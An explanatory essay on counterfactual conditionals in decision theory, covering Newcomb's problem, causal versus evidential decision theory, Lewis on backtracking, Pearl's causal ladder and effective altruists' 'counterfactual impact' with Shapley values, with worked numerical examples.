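# Counterfactual reasoning in decision theory and how it goes wrong

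## Why does a chooser ask what would happen?

Decision theory studies how someone should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most work in the field starts with a chooser who estimates how well each of her options would turn out and takes the one with the best estimate. Her estimates rest on conditionals, which are sentences of the form "if A, then C". The ones that matter most to her have the form "if I were to do A, C would happen", and philosophers call these counterfactuals. Different ways of working out whether a counterfactual is true sometimes favor different acts.

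A woman about to go for a long walk has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. She dislikes carrying it in sunshine, but she dislikes getting wet more. To compare her options, she has to estimate how the walk would go with the umbrella and how it would go without it. One of those walks will never happen, and she doesn't yet know which. If she had ten options, nine of her estimates would be about things she never does. She can't avoid this by considering only the option she will take, because then she would have nothing to compare it with.

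After deciding, a chooser can partly check her estimate for the option she turned down. If she took an umbrella and it rained, she concludes that she would have got wet without it. She is assuming that it would have rained anyway, which is so safe an assumption here that she will hardly notice making it.

### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* opens with the example of the walk and uses it to introduce the standard vocabulary. Acts are what the chooser can do. States are the facts outside her control that affect how things turn out, here whether it rains. An outcome is what she gets from a given act in a given state. Her credence in a state is her confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the utility of an outcome is a number measuring how strongly she prefers it.

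| | It rains (credence 0.6) | It does not rain (credence 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry, with an umbrella to carry (utility 5) | dry, with an umbrella to carry (utility 5) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (utility 0) | dry, with free hands (utility 10) |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

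The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose she gives 4 to carrying the umbrella, 2 to getting wet and 8 to walking dry with free hands. She still ranks the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it is now the better choice.

In general form, the expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all its possible outcomes o, of P(o if A) × U(o), where P is probability and U is utility. The contested part of this formula is the meaning of "if".

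In the umbrella example, the probability of rain was the same in both rows of the table because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Often, though, the probability of a state depends on the act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that, whether or not she passes, she will have more fun if she doesn't study, so she shouldn't. She is appealing to dominance, where one act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state. Her argument fails because studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. If she studies, she values passing at 1 and failing at −8; if she doesn't, she values passing at 5 and failing at −2. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 +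 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

So for each act, a chooser needs a probability for each outcome, supposing they perform it. Supposing an act is less straightforward than it looks, because English has two ways of supposing things.

### Two kinds of "if"

The standard pair of examples, from Ernest Adams in 1970, concerns the murder of President Kennedy:

- "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did."
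- "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have."

Nearly everyone accepts that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, because somebody shot him. The claim that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have is much bolder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that Oswald acted alone as far as anyone knows, and in that case nobody would have killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't.

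The first sentence is an indicative conditional, a guide to what to believe on learning that the if-clause is true. For example, anyone who found out tomorrow that Oswald was innocent should start looking for another gunman. The second is a counterfactual, which describes how things would have gone had the if-clause been true. Despite its name, a counterfactual need not run counter to any fact. A doctor may argue that Jones swallowed arsenic by saying that if he had, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now. The if-clause of a counterfactual can be true, false or undecided. When it describes a choice someone hasn't yet made, it is undecided for her.

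The two forms can also be very close in meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), a man warns a friend, "If you go in you will get hurt." The friend stays outside and the roof falls in. The man then says that if his friend had gone in, he would have got hurt, and he thinks he is repeating what he said before. Some philosophers conclude that "will" conditionals about the future belong with the counterfactuals and not with the first Oswald sentence. Jonathan Bennett took that view in 1988 but had changed his mind by 1995. The traditional grouping by grammar makes "if I take the umbrella, I will stay dry" an indicative and "if I were to take the umbrella, I would stay dry" a counterfactual. People who are deciding what to do switch between the two all the time, which does no harm in the umbrella case.

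Probability theory's version of supposing something is conditional probability. The probability of C given A is the probability of C among the cases in which A holds, usually defined as P(A and C) / P(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates it with a coin of unknown bias. For a numerical version, suppose that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The probability of heads is 3/4 on the first toss and 3/4 on the second, and the probability of heads on both is 5/8. Given heads on the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is therefore 5/8 divided by 3/4, or 5/6. It is higher than 3/4 only because the first toss is evidence about the coin, since the first toss has no effect on the second.

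Conditional probability behaves like the indicative "if". Someone who is certain that a gunman killed Kennedy gives a probability of almost 1 to someone else having killed him, given that Oswald didn't. She can still think it very unlikely that someone else would have killed him if Oswald had stayed at home.

The ratio is undefined when P(A) is zero, so a chooser who is certain that she won't do A has no conditional probability, on this definition, with which to evaluate A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a broader objection from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who held that a person who is still deliberating shouldn't assign probabilities to her own acts at all. If they are right, the ratio lacks a denominator in every decision.

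### Newcomb's problem

The student with the exam can use either kind of "if", because studying would help her pass and news that she had studied would also be a reason to expect a pass. The best-known case in which the two kinds recommend different choices was invented by William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California. Robert Nozick, then writing a philosophy dissertation on rational choice, heard it in 1963 from Martin David Kruskal of Princeton. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), he heard it at a cocktail party that he later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick introduced the puzzle to philosophers generally in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

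A player faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes, and she keeps whatever is inside. The night before, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is right 99 percent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. The player knows all of this except what he forecast, and nothing she does now can affect what is in the boxes. To rule out randomizing as a way around the problem, Nozick added that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects her to decide by tossing a coin.

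| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Some of these details are later conventions. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version, and that he gave no percentage, only "enormous confidence" in the predictor. They use 90 percent, and other writers use 95 or 99. They also repeat Levi's warning that such a figure is ambiguous. "Right 99 percent of the time" could mean the share of one-box takers whose choice the predictor foresaw, or the share of his one-box forecasts that came true, and one figure doesn't determine the other. The first reading is the usual one, and the one that makes the puzzle difficult.

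The case for taking only the opaque box is that nearly everyone who did so went home with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who took both boxes went home with a thousand. The player wants only money, and she can choose which group to join.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed when the player chooses. Whether or not the million is there, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. A friend who could see inside the opaque box and wished the player well would tell her to take both, whatever he saw.

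Nozick tried the puzzle on many people. Almost all of them thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly on what it was, and many on each side thought the other side was being silly. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39 percent favored taking both boxes and 31 percent favored taking one.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the chooser picks the act with the best expected result while holding fixed everything her act does not influence, including the past, so she takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she calculates each act's expected result using probabilities conditional on that act and picks the best, so she takes one box.

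### The question behind both theories

Allan Gibbard and William Harper contrasted these two theories in a 1978 paper, starting from a claim that seems obvious. They wrote that when a person weighs a major decision, it is rational for her to ask, for each act she is considering, what would happen if she performed it. Rational choice therefore involves counterfactuals. The walker with her umbrella reasons this way.

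The question is incomplete until someone decides which facts, other than the act itself, to hold fixed. In an example from W. V. Quine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, one speaker says that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and another says he would have used catapults. The first speaker keeps Caesar's brutality and gives him modern weapons, while the second keeps him to the weapons he knew. Both can be right, and the conversation usually makes it clear which claim is relevant.

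A player in Newcomb's problem asks what would happen if she took both boxes. If she holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, she would get $1,000 more than by taking that box alone. If she holds the predictor's accuracy fixed instead, the opaque box would almost certainly be empty. The story includes both facts, and the wording of her question allows either reading. A person can easily hear one reading and never notice the other, which may be a large part of why one-boxers and two-boxers each find their own view obvious.

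A further difficulty is that a chooser, unlike a historian wondering about Caesar in Korea, controls whether her if-clause comes true. She uses her answer to "what would happen if I took both?" in deciding whether to take both. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studied her the night before and presumably considered how she reasons. If she notices herself leaning toward both boxes, she has some evidence that he predicted this, so her credence that the million is there should drop before she takes either box.

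## What does "counterfactual" mean in arguments about action?

People who argue about what to do use the word "counterfactual" for sentences about what would happen, events that never took place, questions about why one patient died, and the good that a donation does. Each use is reasonable in its own setting. People make mistakes when they take a claim that is true in one use and draw a conclusion that follows only in another.

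### Options that are still open

A woman deciding whether to accept a job offer says, "If I were to move to Leeds, I would see my parents more." Philosophers call her sentence a counterfactual, whether or not she ends up moving.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the label "counterfactual" "promotes a confusion worth dispelling", because it suggests that the if-clause has to be false. The standard counterexample comes from a 1951 note by Alan Ross Anderson, in which a doctor uses such a conditional to argue that Jones swallowed arsenic. If her conditional implied that he hadn't swallowed any, she would be contradicting her own conclusion. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare have a shorter example. One person warns another that if "they" were to find out, he would be in big trouble, and he replies that he has already told them. The if-clause is therefore true, and he concludes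 from the warning that he is in trouble.

Usage varies. Some writers keep "counterfactual" for conditionals with false if-clauses and call the wider class "subjunctive conditionals". Hoerl, McCormack and Beck, in *Understanding Counterfactuals and Causation*, describe a similar split over a gardener who says that a plant would flower next year if she were to prune it soon. On a narrow view, her sentence isn't a genuine counterfactual, because it hardly differs in meaning from "If I prune this plant, it will flower". On a broad view, even this second sentence is a counterfactual.

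Until the woman chooses, her thoughts about life in Leeds and her thoughts about staying are equally hypothetical, and both bear on her choice. Someone who mistakes "counterfactual" for "false" may think that she has already turned Leeds down, or that her thoughts about life there are daydreams irrelevant to her decision.

### Explaining and blaming

Someone who says "If I hadn't taken the highway, I wouldn't have been late" knows how the journey went and is explaining the result. The EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* uses a single definition for this kind of case and for cases where the choice is still open. But the speaker now has information that he lacked when he set out, which is easy to forget when judging his choice.

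Hoyer (2006), in *The meaning of counterfactuals*, gives an example in which a player bets for her team on whether two dice will both show six. The team wins a dollar if she is right and loses a dollar if she is wrong. She bets against two sixes, and two sixes come up. If she had bet the other way, her team would have won. But the chance of two sixes is 1 in 36, so her bet was worth 35/36 − 1/36 of a dollar on average, or about 94 cents, and the other bet would have lost the same amount on average. Her teammates should thank her, and they would be mistaken to take "we would have won" as a criticism of her choice.

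Even the claim that they would have won assumes that the dice would have fallen the same way. Hoerl and colleagues report a similar point from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington about someone who says, "If I had bet on heads, I would have won." The speaker is right if the coin landed heads and her bet had no influence on it, but she may well be wrong if the coin was tossed by a swindler who could control how it landed.

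Hoyer concluded that a law that assigns responsibility in this way is flawed. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose book Hoyer was questioning, replied that the law also serves to compensate people. Suppose a few patients are allergic to a drug, its maker sells it without a warning, and one of them dies. The doctor followed accepted practice and isn't at fault, but someone should still pay compensation if it can be shown that the patient would have lived without the drug. The conditional about the past helps determine who is owed money, even though the doctor's decision may have been a good one.

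### Events and worlds that are not actual

According to *katriel's Quick Takes* (katriel, 2026), most people use "counterfactual" to mean only that something didn't happen. For example, after engineers strengthen a cracked bridge, one of them might say, "The collapse is counterfactual now." Here the word is an adjective describing an event, and the sentence contains no "if".

"If we had left the bridge alone, it would have collapsed" can be a reason for spending money on the bridge, even though the collapse never happened. The statement is about a real bridge with real cracks, and the engineers had evidence for it. A critic who says that a collapse which never happened can't be a reason has confused the event with the conditional. The opposite mistake is to treat the world in which the bridge fell as another place where an act has results, and to add those results to the ones here. Whether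 a payoff in such a world can ever be a reason to act is a separate and much harder question.

The word can also be a noun. A reply to katriel gives the example of someone considering job A who says, "my counterfactual is job B", meaning the job she would take instead. Evaluators of aid programs use the noun too. Giving What We Can's *Counterfactual thinking* says that the control group in a randomized trial represents the counterfactual. The control group's outcomes actually happen, and researchers use them as evidence of how the treated group would have fared without the treatment. An evaluator who calls the control group "the counterfactual" can forget that its outcomes are only evidence, and that this evidence is only as good as the match between the groups.

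### Pearl's third rung

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, and calls only those on the third rung counterfactual. Questions on the first rung are about what one observation indicates about another. Questions on the second are about the effects of interventions, such as what would happen to the death rate if doctors gave everyone a certain drug. Questions on the third are about what would have happened in a particular case, given what was observed in it, such as whether Joe, who took the drug and died, would have lived without it.

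In his blog post *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), Pearl explains that one can phrase an intervention as a counterfactual but doesn't have to. If the question is about averages over a population, a causal diagram and the right data will answer it. He says that experiments can't settle some questions about individuals.

For example, suppose a trial finds that half the patients who take a drug die, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may kill half of all patients and save the other half, who would have died without it. The trial would come out the same either way. But in the first case Joe would have died anyway, and in the second he would have lived without the drug. The trial's finding of no effect is an answer on the second rung, so it can't settle whether the drug killed Joe, which is a question on the third.

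Children may take a similar shortcut. Some psychologists whose work Hoerl and colleagues introduce think that a young child asked what would have happened if x hadn't happened just imagines a situation without x and says what usually follows. This gives the right answer in simple stories. On this view, genuine counterfactual thinking also involves keeping in mind what actually happened, and parts of that ability don't fully develop until age 10 or 12.

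Hoyer's main question to Pearl was whether someone making a decision needs the third rung at all. He thought she needs only P(future | do(action), see(context)), the probability of what will follow given what she does and what she has already seen. Pearl had argued in his book that decisions usually call for counterfactuals. One of his examples was the question of what demand would be if we set the price of a product at p₁, given that the price is now p₀. Hoyer proposed adding tomorrow's price and demand to the model. Answering the question then means predicting tomorrow's demand under an intervention that sets the price at p₁, with today's price, p₀, as evidence.

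Pearl replied that the context sometimes includes consequences of the action. In his notation, P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y if we do x and *later* observe z. A doctor who sees a fever and then gives a drug is in a different position from one who gives the drug and then sees a fever. If the model doesn't include times, this notation can't express the first doctor's question, but counterfactual notation can. Pearl also said that the confusion disappears once the model includes times, so Hoyer's point still seems to hold for anyone who can say what she saw before she acted.

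The dispute has continued in medicine. In 2023 Scott Mueller and Pearl claimed that a counterfactual approach is "vital" for effective decision-making policies. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) responds with a general result that analyses with and without counterfactuals always agree about harm, so people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in "uncontroversial settings". That restriction matters because a doctor who thinks it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one might well care whether a drug does nothing or kills half of patients and saves the other half, even though the death rate is the same.

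The two vocabularies can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Hoyer says that choosers don't need counterfactuals, while Gibbard and Harper say that rational choice involves them. But Gibbard and Harper are asking "What would happen if I did this?", which is a question on Pearl's second rung, and Hoyer agrees that choosers have to ask it.

### Counterfactual impact

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. They often say things like "My donation had a counterfactual impact of ten lives." The speaker means that ten people are alive who would otherwise have died, though an outsider might think the ten lives were not really saved. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, measures the good someone achieves by the difference between what happens as a result of her actions and what would have happened anyway.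 Davidmanheim (2023) quotes him on this in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes this as a formula, in which an agent's impact is the value of the world with her minus the value of the world without her.

The phrase "counterfactual donation" uses the word in the same sense. Suppose someone offers to give $50 to a malaria charity if his friend does something. If he would give the $50 anyway, his friend's action makes no difference to the charity. *What should counterfactual donation mean*, a 2017 post, explains that calling the offer counterfactual is meant to let the friend reason as if she were causing the donation.

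Estimates of what donors would otherwise have done are unreliable. Rethink Priorities' *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving* (August 2026) describes data from 22 organizations that advise donors. Among the organizations that used roughly similar surveys, about 60 percent of the apparent difference between estimates came from their methods rather than their donors.

The calculation also has to include how other people would respond. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a 2018 post, describes a hypothetical case in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. Suppose, as Sempere does, that Gates would otherwise have spent its money on something half as valuable. The malaria charity's impact is then worth 1,000,000 + 400,000 − 200,000, or $1.2 million of nets. A calculation that ignored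 the charity's effect on Gates's spending would give only $1 million.

Suppose a rescue saves 100 lives if two groups both take part, and none if either pulls out. Each group then has a counterfactual impact of 100 − 0 = 100 lives, and the two impacts add up to 200, although only 100 people were in danger.

Each group's figure of 100 is correct. It is the difference between the number of people who actually lived and the number who would have lived if only that group had pulled out. The two groups' joint impact is how many fewer people would have lived if both had pulled out, which is also 100. Adding the separate figures is a mistake because it counts the same 100 people twice.

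People who want shares that add up to the total can use the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Covarrubias, in *Shapley values*, describes it loosely as an average of an agent's counterfactual impact over all the ways the participants could have come together. If the first group arrives first, it adds nothing, and the second group then adds 100. If the second group arrives first, it adds nothing, and the first group then adds 100. Each group's average is (0 + 100) / 2 = 50.

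Dividing counterfactual impacts by the number of contributors wouldn't always work. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and Sempere points out that if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it. Each therefore had a counterfactual impact of zero, and dividing zero still gives zero. Shapley values instead credit each man with half the value of calculus.

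Dividing the lives a group saves among its members is a way to assign credit, but a person's share can be a poor guide to what to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that people should judge an act by the difference it makes rather than by its share of the total. In one of his cases, retold in Philosophy Now, four people are all needed to save 100 lives, but one of them could instead save 50 other people alone. If she compares those 50 with her share of the joint rescue, which is 25, she will leave and the 100 will die. She should compare the 100 who live if she joins with the 50 who live if she doesn't.

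A defender of Shapley values can reply that if the other three have already committed themselves, their choices count as fixed and only hers is open. Sempere notes that with only one agent in the calculation, the Shapley value is the same as counterfactual impact. So she can use it to make the right choice once the credit is no longer divided among several agents.

The harder cases are those in which several people are still deciding. Sempere takes one from a comment on the 2018 post. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If a half-funded project achieves nothing, the totals are:

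| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to Q | 10 | 20 |

Alice and Bob each have an impact of 15 when both give to P, but only 10 when one gives to Q and the other to R. Sempere concludes that people who maximize their own counterfactual impact will choose P and do less good overall. But Alice's 15 depends on Bob giving to P, and her 10 depends on him giving to R, so she can't choose between the two figures by herself. If Bob is going to give to R, she does best by giving to Q. If he is going to give to P and they can't talk, she does best by joining him, and the total stays at 15. If they can talk, she also has the option of persuading him to switch, which adds 5.

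A donor can make the same mistake. Suppose each of the two rescue groups costs $300,000 to run, and she is willing to spend up to $5,000 per life. Taken separately, each group seems to save 100 lives at $3,000 each, so she funds both. But together they save only 100 lives, so she has spent $6,000 per life. Funding one group would have been a bargain if the other had been going ahead without her. Since neither would run without her, she needed to compare funding both with funding neither.

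In 1984 Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. He rejected this view in a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, writing that the mistake had been his and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together.

### "I did it for counterfactual reasons"

Someone who says she acted for counterfactual reasons could mean that she acted because of what her act would bring about, because of how that result compares with the alternative, or because of what happens in a world that is not actual. These three kinds of reason can lead to different choices.

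Effective Altruism Concepts repeats an example about a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations that another surgeon would probably have performed if she hadn't taken the job. Suppose the job is at a city hospital, and she also has offers from a rural clinic and a small island. An equally good surgeon will take the hospital post if she turns it down, but either of the other posts will stay empty without her.

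| Post she takes | Lives her own operations save | Lives saved in all three places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City hospital | 100 | 100 |
| Rural clinic | 30 | 130 |
| Island | 5 | 105 |

If she counts only the people her own operations would save, she chooses the city hospital, where she would save 100. If she instead compares each result with what would happen if she took none of the posts, she chooses the clinic. Without her, 100 people would be saved, so the city post adds nothing, the island adds 5 and the clinic adds 30. She could also choose the clinic without subtracting anything, because it has the largest total in the last column. The example therefore doesn't settle whether "more than would otherwise happen" is ever a reason in its own right.

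To give her a reason of the third kind, suppose that a foundation tossed a coin last month. It would have paid for a vaccination program that saved 1,000 people if the coin had landed heads and it had predicted that she would go to the island after tails. The coin landed tails, as she knows, so there will be no program whatever she does. If she acts for the sake of what would have happened after heads, she goes to the island, and 25 fewer people live than if she had gone to the clinic.

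## How do the causal and evidential readings of "if" differ?

Two friends are standing on the roof of a tall building, and the street below is empty. One says to the other, "If you were to jump, you would die." The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a safety net and she would live. The same jump can't both kill her and leave her alive, but Gallow (2021) remarks in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that neither friend seems to have said anything false. Gallow takes the dialogue from a 1977 paper by Frank Jackson.

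According to Gallow, the friends hold different facts fixed. The first keeps the street without a net and works out what would follow from a jump, while the second keeps her own wish to live and works out what would have to be in place before she jumped. But Jackson thought the second friend had confused an indicative conditional with a counterfactual, and that her claim was false as a counterfactual.

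### Letting the past differ

*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979) gives the standard account of this contrast, using the example of two men, Jim and Jack, who quarreled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud ever to ask for help after such a quarrel, so if he were to ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him.

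Lewis thought counterfactuals are vague and that context settles which facts to hold fixed. People usually hold the past fixed, which he called the standard way of resolving the vagueness. On that reading, if Jim asked Jack for help today, after their quarrel, he would somehow have overcome his pride, and Jack would refuse. But when someone argues from a change in the present back to a change in its causes, listeners tend to go along with it for a while and let the past differ too, which Lewis called backtracking. He noticed that people often word these claims differently. It is more natural to say that there "would have to have been" no quarrel than that there "would have been" none.

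For everyday cases, his rough recipe for the standard reading was to keep the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, make the smallest change that lets the event happen, and then let things develop according to the laws of nature. The change has to start before the event because events take time to come about. If a match was actually lying a foot from the box until noon, then for someone to have struck it at noon, it would have had to start moving a little earlier.

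The causal reading of a counterfactual holds fixed everything that the act doesn't influence, including the past, while the backtracking reading lets the past differ in whatever way would have led to the act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty the night before, well before any run-up to the player's choice. On the causal reading, the contents would be the same whichever option she took, but on the backtracking reading, the box would almost certainly be full if she took it alone and empty if she took both boxes.

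### Two formulas

The two theories fill in the "if" in the formula for expected utility differently. For an act A with possible outcomes o, the expected utility is:

- EDT: the sum of P(o given A) × U(o)
- CDT: the sum of P(if A were done, o would result) × U(o)

Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who worked on conditionals, proposed the causal formula to Lewis in a letter dated May 21, 1972. The letter was published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He had just come across Newcomb's problem and was sure that the only rational choice was to take both boxes, but the usual expected utility calculation seemed to favor taking one. He removed the conflict by replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual. An act can be evidence for something good without helping to bring it about, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason to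 do it. A player who acted for that reason would be changing the evidence while knowing that her act had no effect on the facts.

He added that a player who has taken both boxes should bet that she won't get the million, and that if she had taken one, she should have bet that she would. He didn't think this gave her a reason for regret, since a different choice would have changed only the fair odds. Gibbard and Harper developed the causal formula at length in their 1978 paper.

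To apply both formulas, suppose that utility is proportional to money. Because the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the probability that the million is there is 0.99 given that the player takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both. Under EDT:

- one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If he is right with probability r, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000r and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, so taking one box has the higher expected value whenever r is above 0.5005.

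On the causal reading, the player needs the probability that she would get the million if she took one box. Taking the box doesn't alter its contents, so this probability is her credence, p, that the million is there. The expected payoff is 1,000,000p dollars for taking one box and 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars for taking both, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

The value of p does depend on what she expects to do:

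| What she expects to do | p | Value of one box | Value of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly take one box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Certainly take both | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Both EDT figures appear in this table, the $990,000 at the top left and the $11,000 at the bottom right. Under EDT, she therefore compares the expected payoff of one-boxing for someone who is sure she will one-box with the expected payoff of two-boxing for someone who is sure she will two-box. Under CDT, she compares the two figures in the row that fits her present beliefs.

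In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco discusses a proof that explains the overlap. Among the cases in which the player takes one box, "if I were to take one box, I would get the million" is true exactly when she gets the million. So, given that she takes one box, her credence in the counterfactual equals the probability that she gets the million, which is 0.99. If she evaluates each act's counterfactuals on the assumption that she performs that act, she gets the same numbers as EDT. Fusco shows that the same thing happens in a version of CDT due to Lewis that uses counterfactuals about chances. To get a different answer from EDT, a causal decision theorist has to use the credences she has before assuming that she performs the act.

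### Backtracking and conditional probability

EDT uses conditional probabilities, not backtracking counterfactuals. A conditional probability is how confident one should be in something on learning that someone has acted in a certain way. A backtracking counterfactual is a claim about how things, including the past, would have been if she were to act that way. Calling the claim about the safety net an "evidential counterfactual", or saying that EDT uses evidential counterfactuals, blurs the two, because a conditional probability isn't a counterfactual.

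In the rooftop example, the conditional probability and the backtracking counterfactual can agree. Suppose the woman's brother is at home and knows that a film crew sometimes puts up a net below that building. He thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the net is up today. If there is a net, he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will jump for fun. If there is no net, he puts the chance that she will jump at 1 in 100,000. The probability that she jumps into a net is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the probability that she jumps without one is 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.0000099. Given that she jumps, the probability of a net is 0.005 / 0.0050099, or 99.8 percent. He also accepts the backtracking counterfactual that if she were to jump, there would be a net.

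The woman can see that the street is empty. She may think there is a one in a million chance of a net she hasn't noticed, but such a net wouldn't make her any more likely to jump. So for her, the probability of a net given that she jumps is still one in a million. If she found herself falling, she would conclude that she had gone mad or slipped. The backtracking counterfactual is as true for her as for her brother because, with her wish to live held fixed, she would jump only if there were a net.

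Suppose someone offers her $100 to jump. On the causal reading, she would die if she jumped. Her death is also almost certain conditional on her jumping, so followers of CDT and EDT would both refuse. On the backtracking reading, she would land safely in a net and be $100 richer, so someone who used backtracking counterfactuals in Stalnaker's formula would tell her to jump.

In Newcomb's problem the two are much harder to tell apart. On the backtracking reading, if the player were to take both boxes, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, and the opaque box would be empty. Putting those counterfactuals into Stalnaker's formula gives expected values of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same as EDT. A one-boxer can therefore defend her choice with either EDT or backtracking counterfactuals, but if she relies on backtracking, she needs to explain why it is appropriate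 here and not in the roof example.

### Is Newcomb's problem a special context?

Terence Horgan's *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981) accepts Lewis's account of vagueness and argues that Newcomb's problem is one of the contexts that call for backtracking. The argument uses act-independent knowledge, which a chooser has without relying on any evidence about which act she will perform. The player knows the predictor's record before she has any idea what she will do, so she knows act-independently that her choice will very probably match his prediction.

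Two of the four possible payoffs, $1,001,000 and $0, require a mismatch between the prediction and the choice. Horgan thought that a player could reasonably ignore these two, which leaves a choice between $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. The causal comparison has to include them. It is between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 if the million is there, and between $0 and $1,000 if it isn't, so each pair includes a payoff that she is almost certain not to get.

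On the roof, by contrast, the woman can see that there is no net, and she does not know that any jump of hers would come with one. So Horgan's condition does separate the two cases.

In *against newcomb*, the blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) denies that the player can have this kind of knowledge either. The post argues that to know her act will match the prediction, she would have to know both what the predictor forecast and what she will do, and the second isn't act-independent. This seems too strict, since people can know that a good thermometer will be right tomorrow without knowing how warm it will be. According to the post, knowledge based on such a link disappears once the player is really deliberating. But the predictor may have studied how she deliberates, and then he could still be reliable.

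Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, had already disputed Gibbard and Harper's claims about which of the relevant counterfactuals are true and how probable they are. If those claims are wrong, the causal formula no longer yields two-boxing as Gibbard and Harper said it did. Hunter and Richter concluded that this use of counterfactuals doesn't adequately represent rational choice.

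Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives a detailed argument of this type. Gibbard and Harper assume that the million would be there if the player took one box if and only if it would be there if she took both. Dorst asks what makes the predictor reliable. A natural answer is that he predicts correctly in nearly all nearby possible situations in which the player faces this choice. Suppose he is right in all of them. Then if she took one box, he would have predicted one, and if she took both, he would have predicted both. With utilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101 for the four payoffs, Gibbard and Harper's own formula gives 100 for one box and 10 for both.

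This depends on which situations count as nearby. Suppose the player takes one box and finds the million. By Lewis's recipe, the nearest situation in which she takes both has the same past until moments before her choice, so the million is still in the box and the predictor is wrong. Dorst's calculation instead uses a situation in which the prediction was different the night before. That is the backtracking reading again, which a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept.

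A causal decision theorist may not be able to claim that ordinary English supports her reading. Gibbard and Harper hold that when a player takes one box, the sentence "if she were to take both, the predictor would have foreseen it" is false, even if the predictor is always right. *Two-boxing is irrational* calls this "dubious" as a claim about English, because people often let such sentences backtrack. A causal decision theorist can agree. Lewis himself said that English allows both readings, and Gallow notes that the conditionals in a theory of rational choice may differ from the English ones they were based on. Ordinary usage can't show which reading should guide action.

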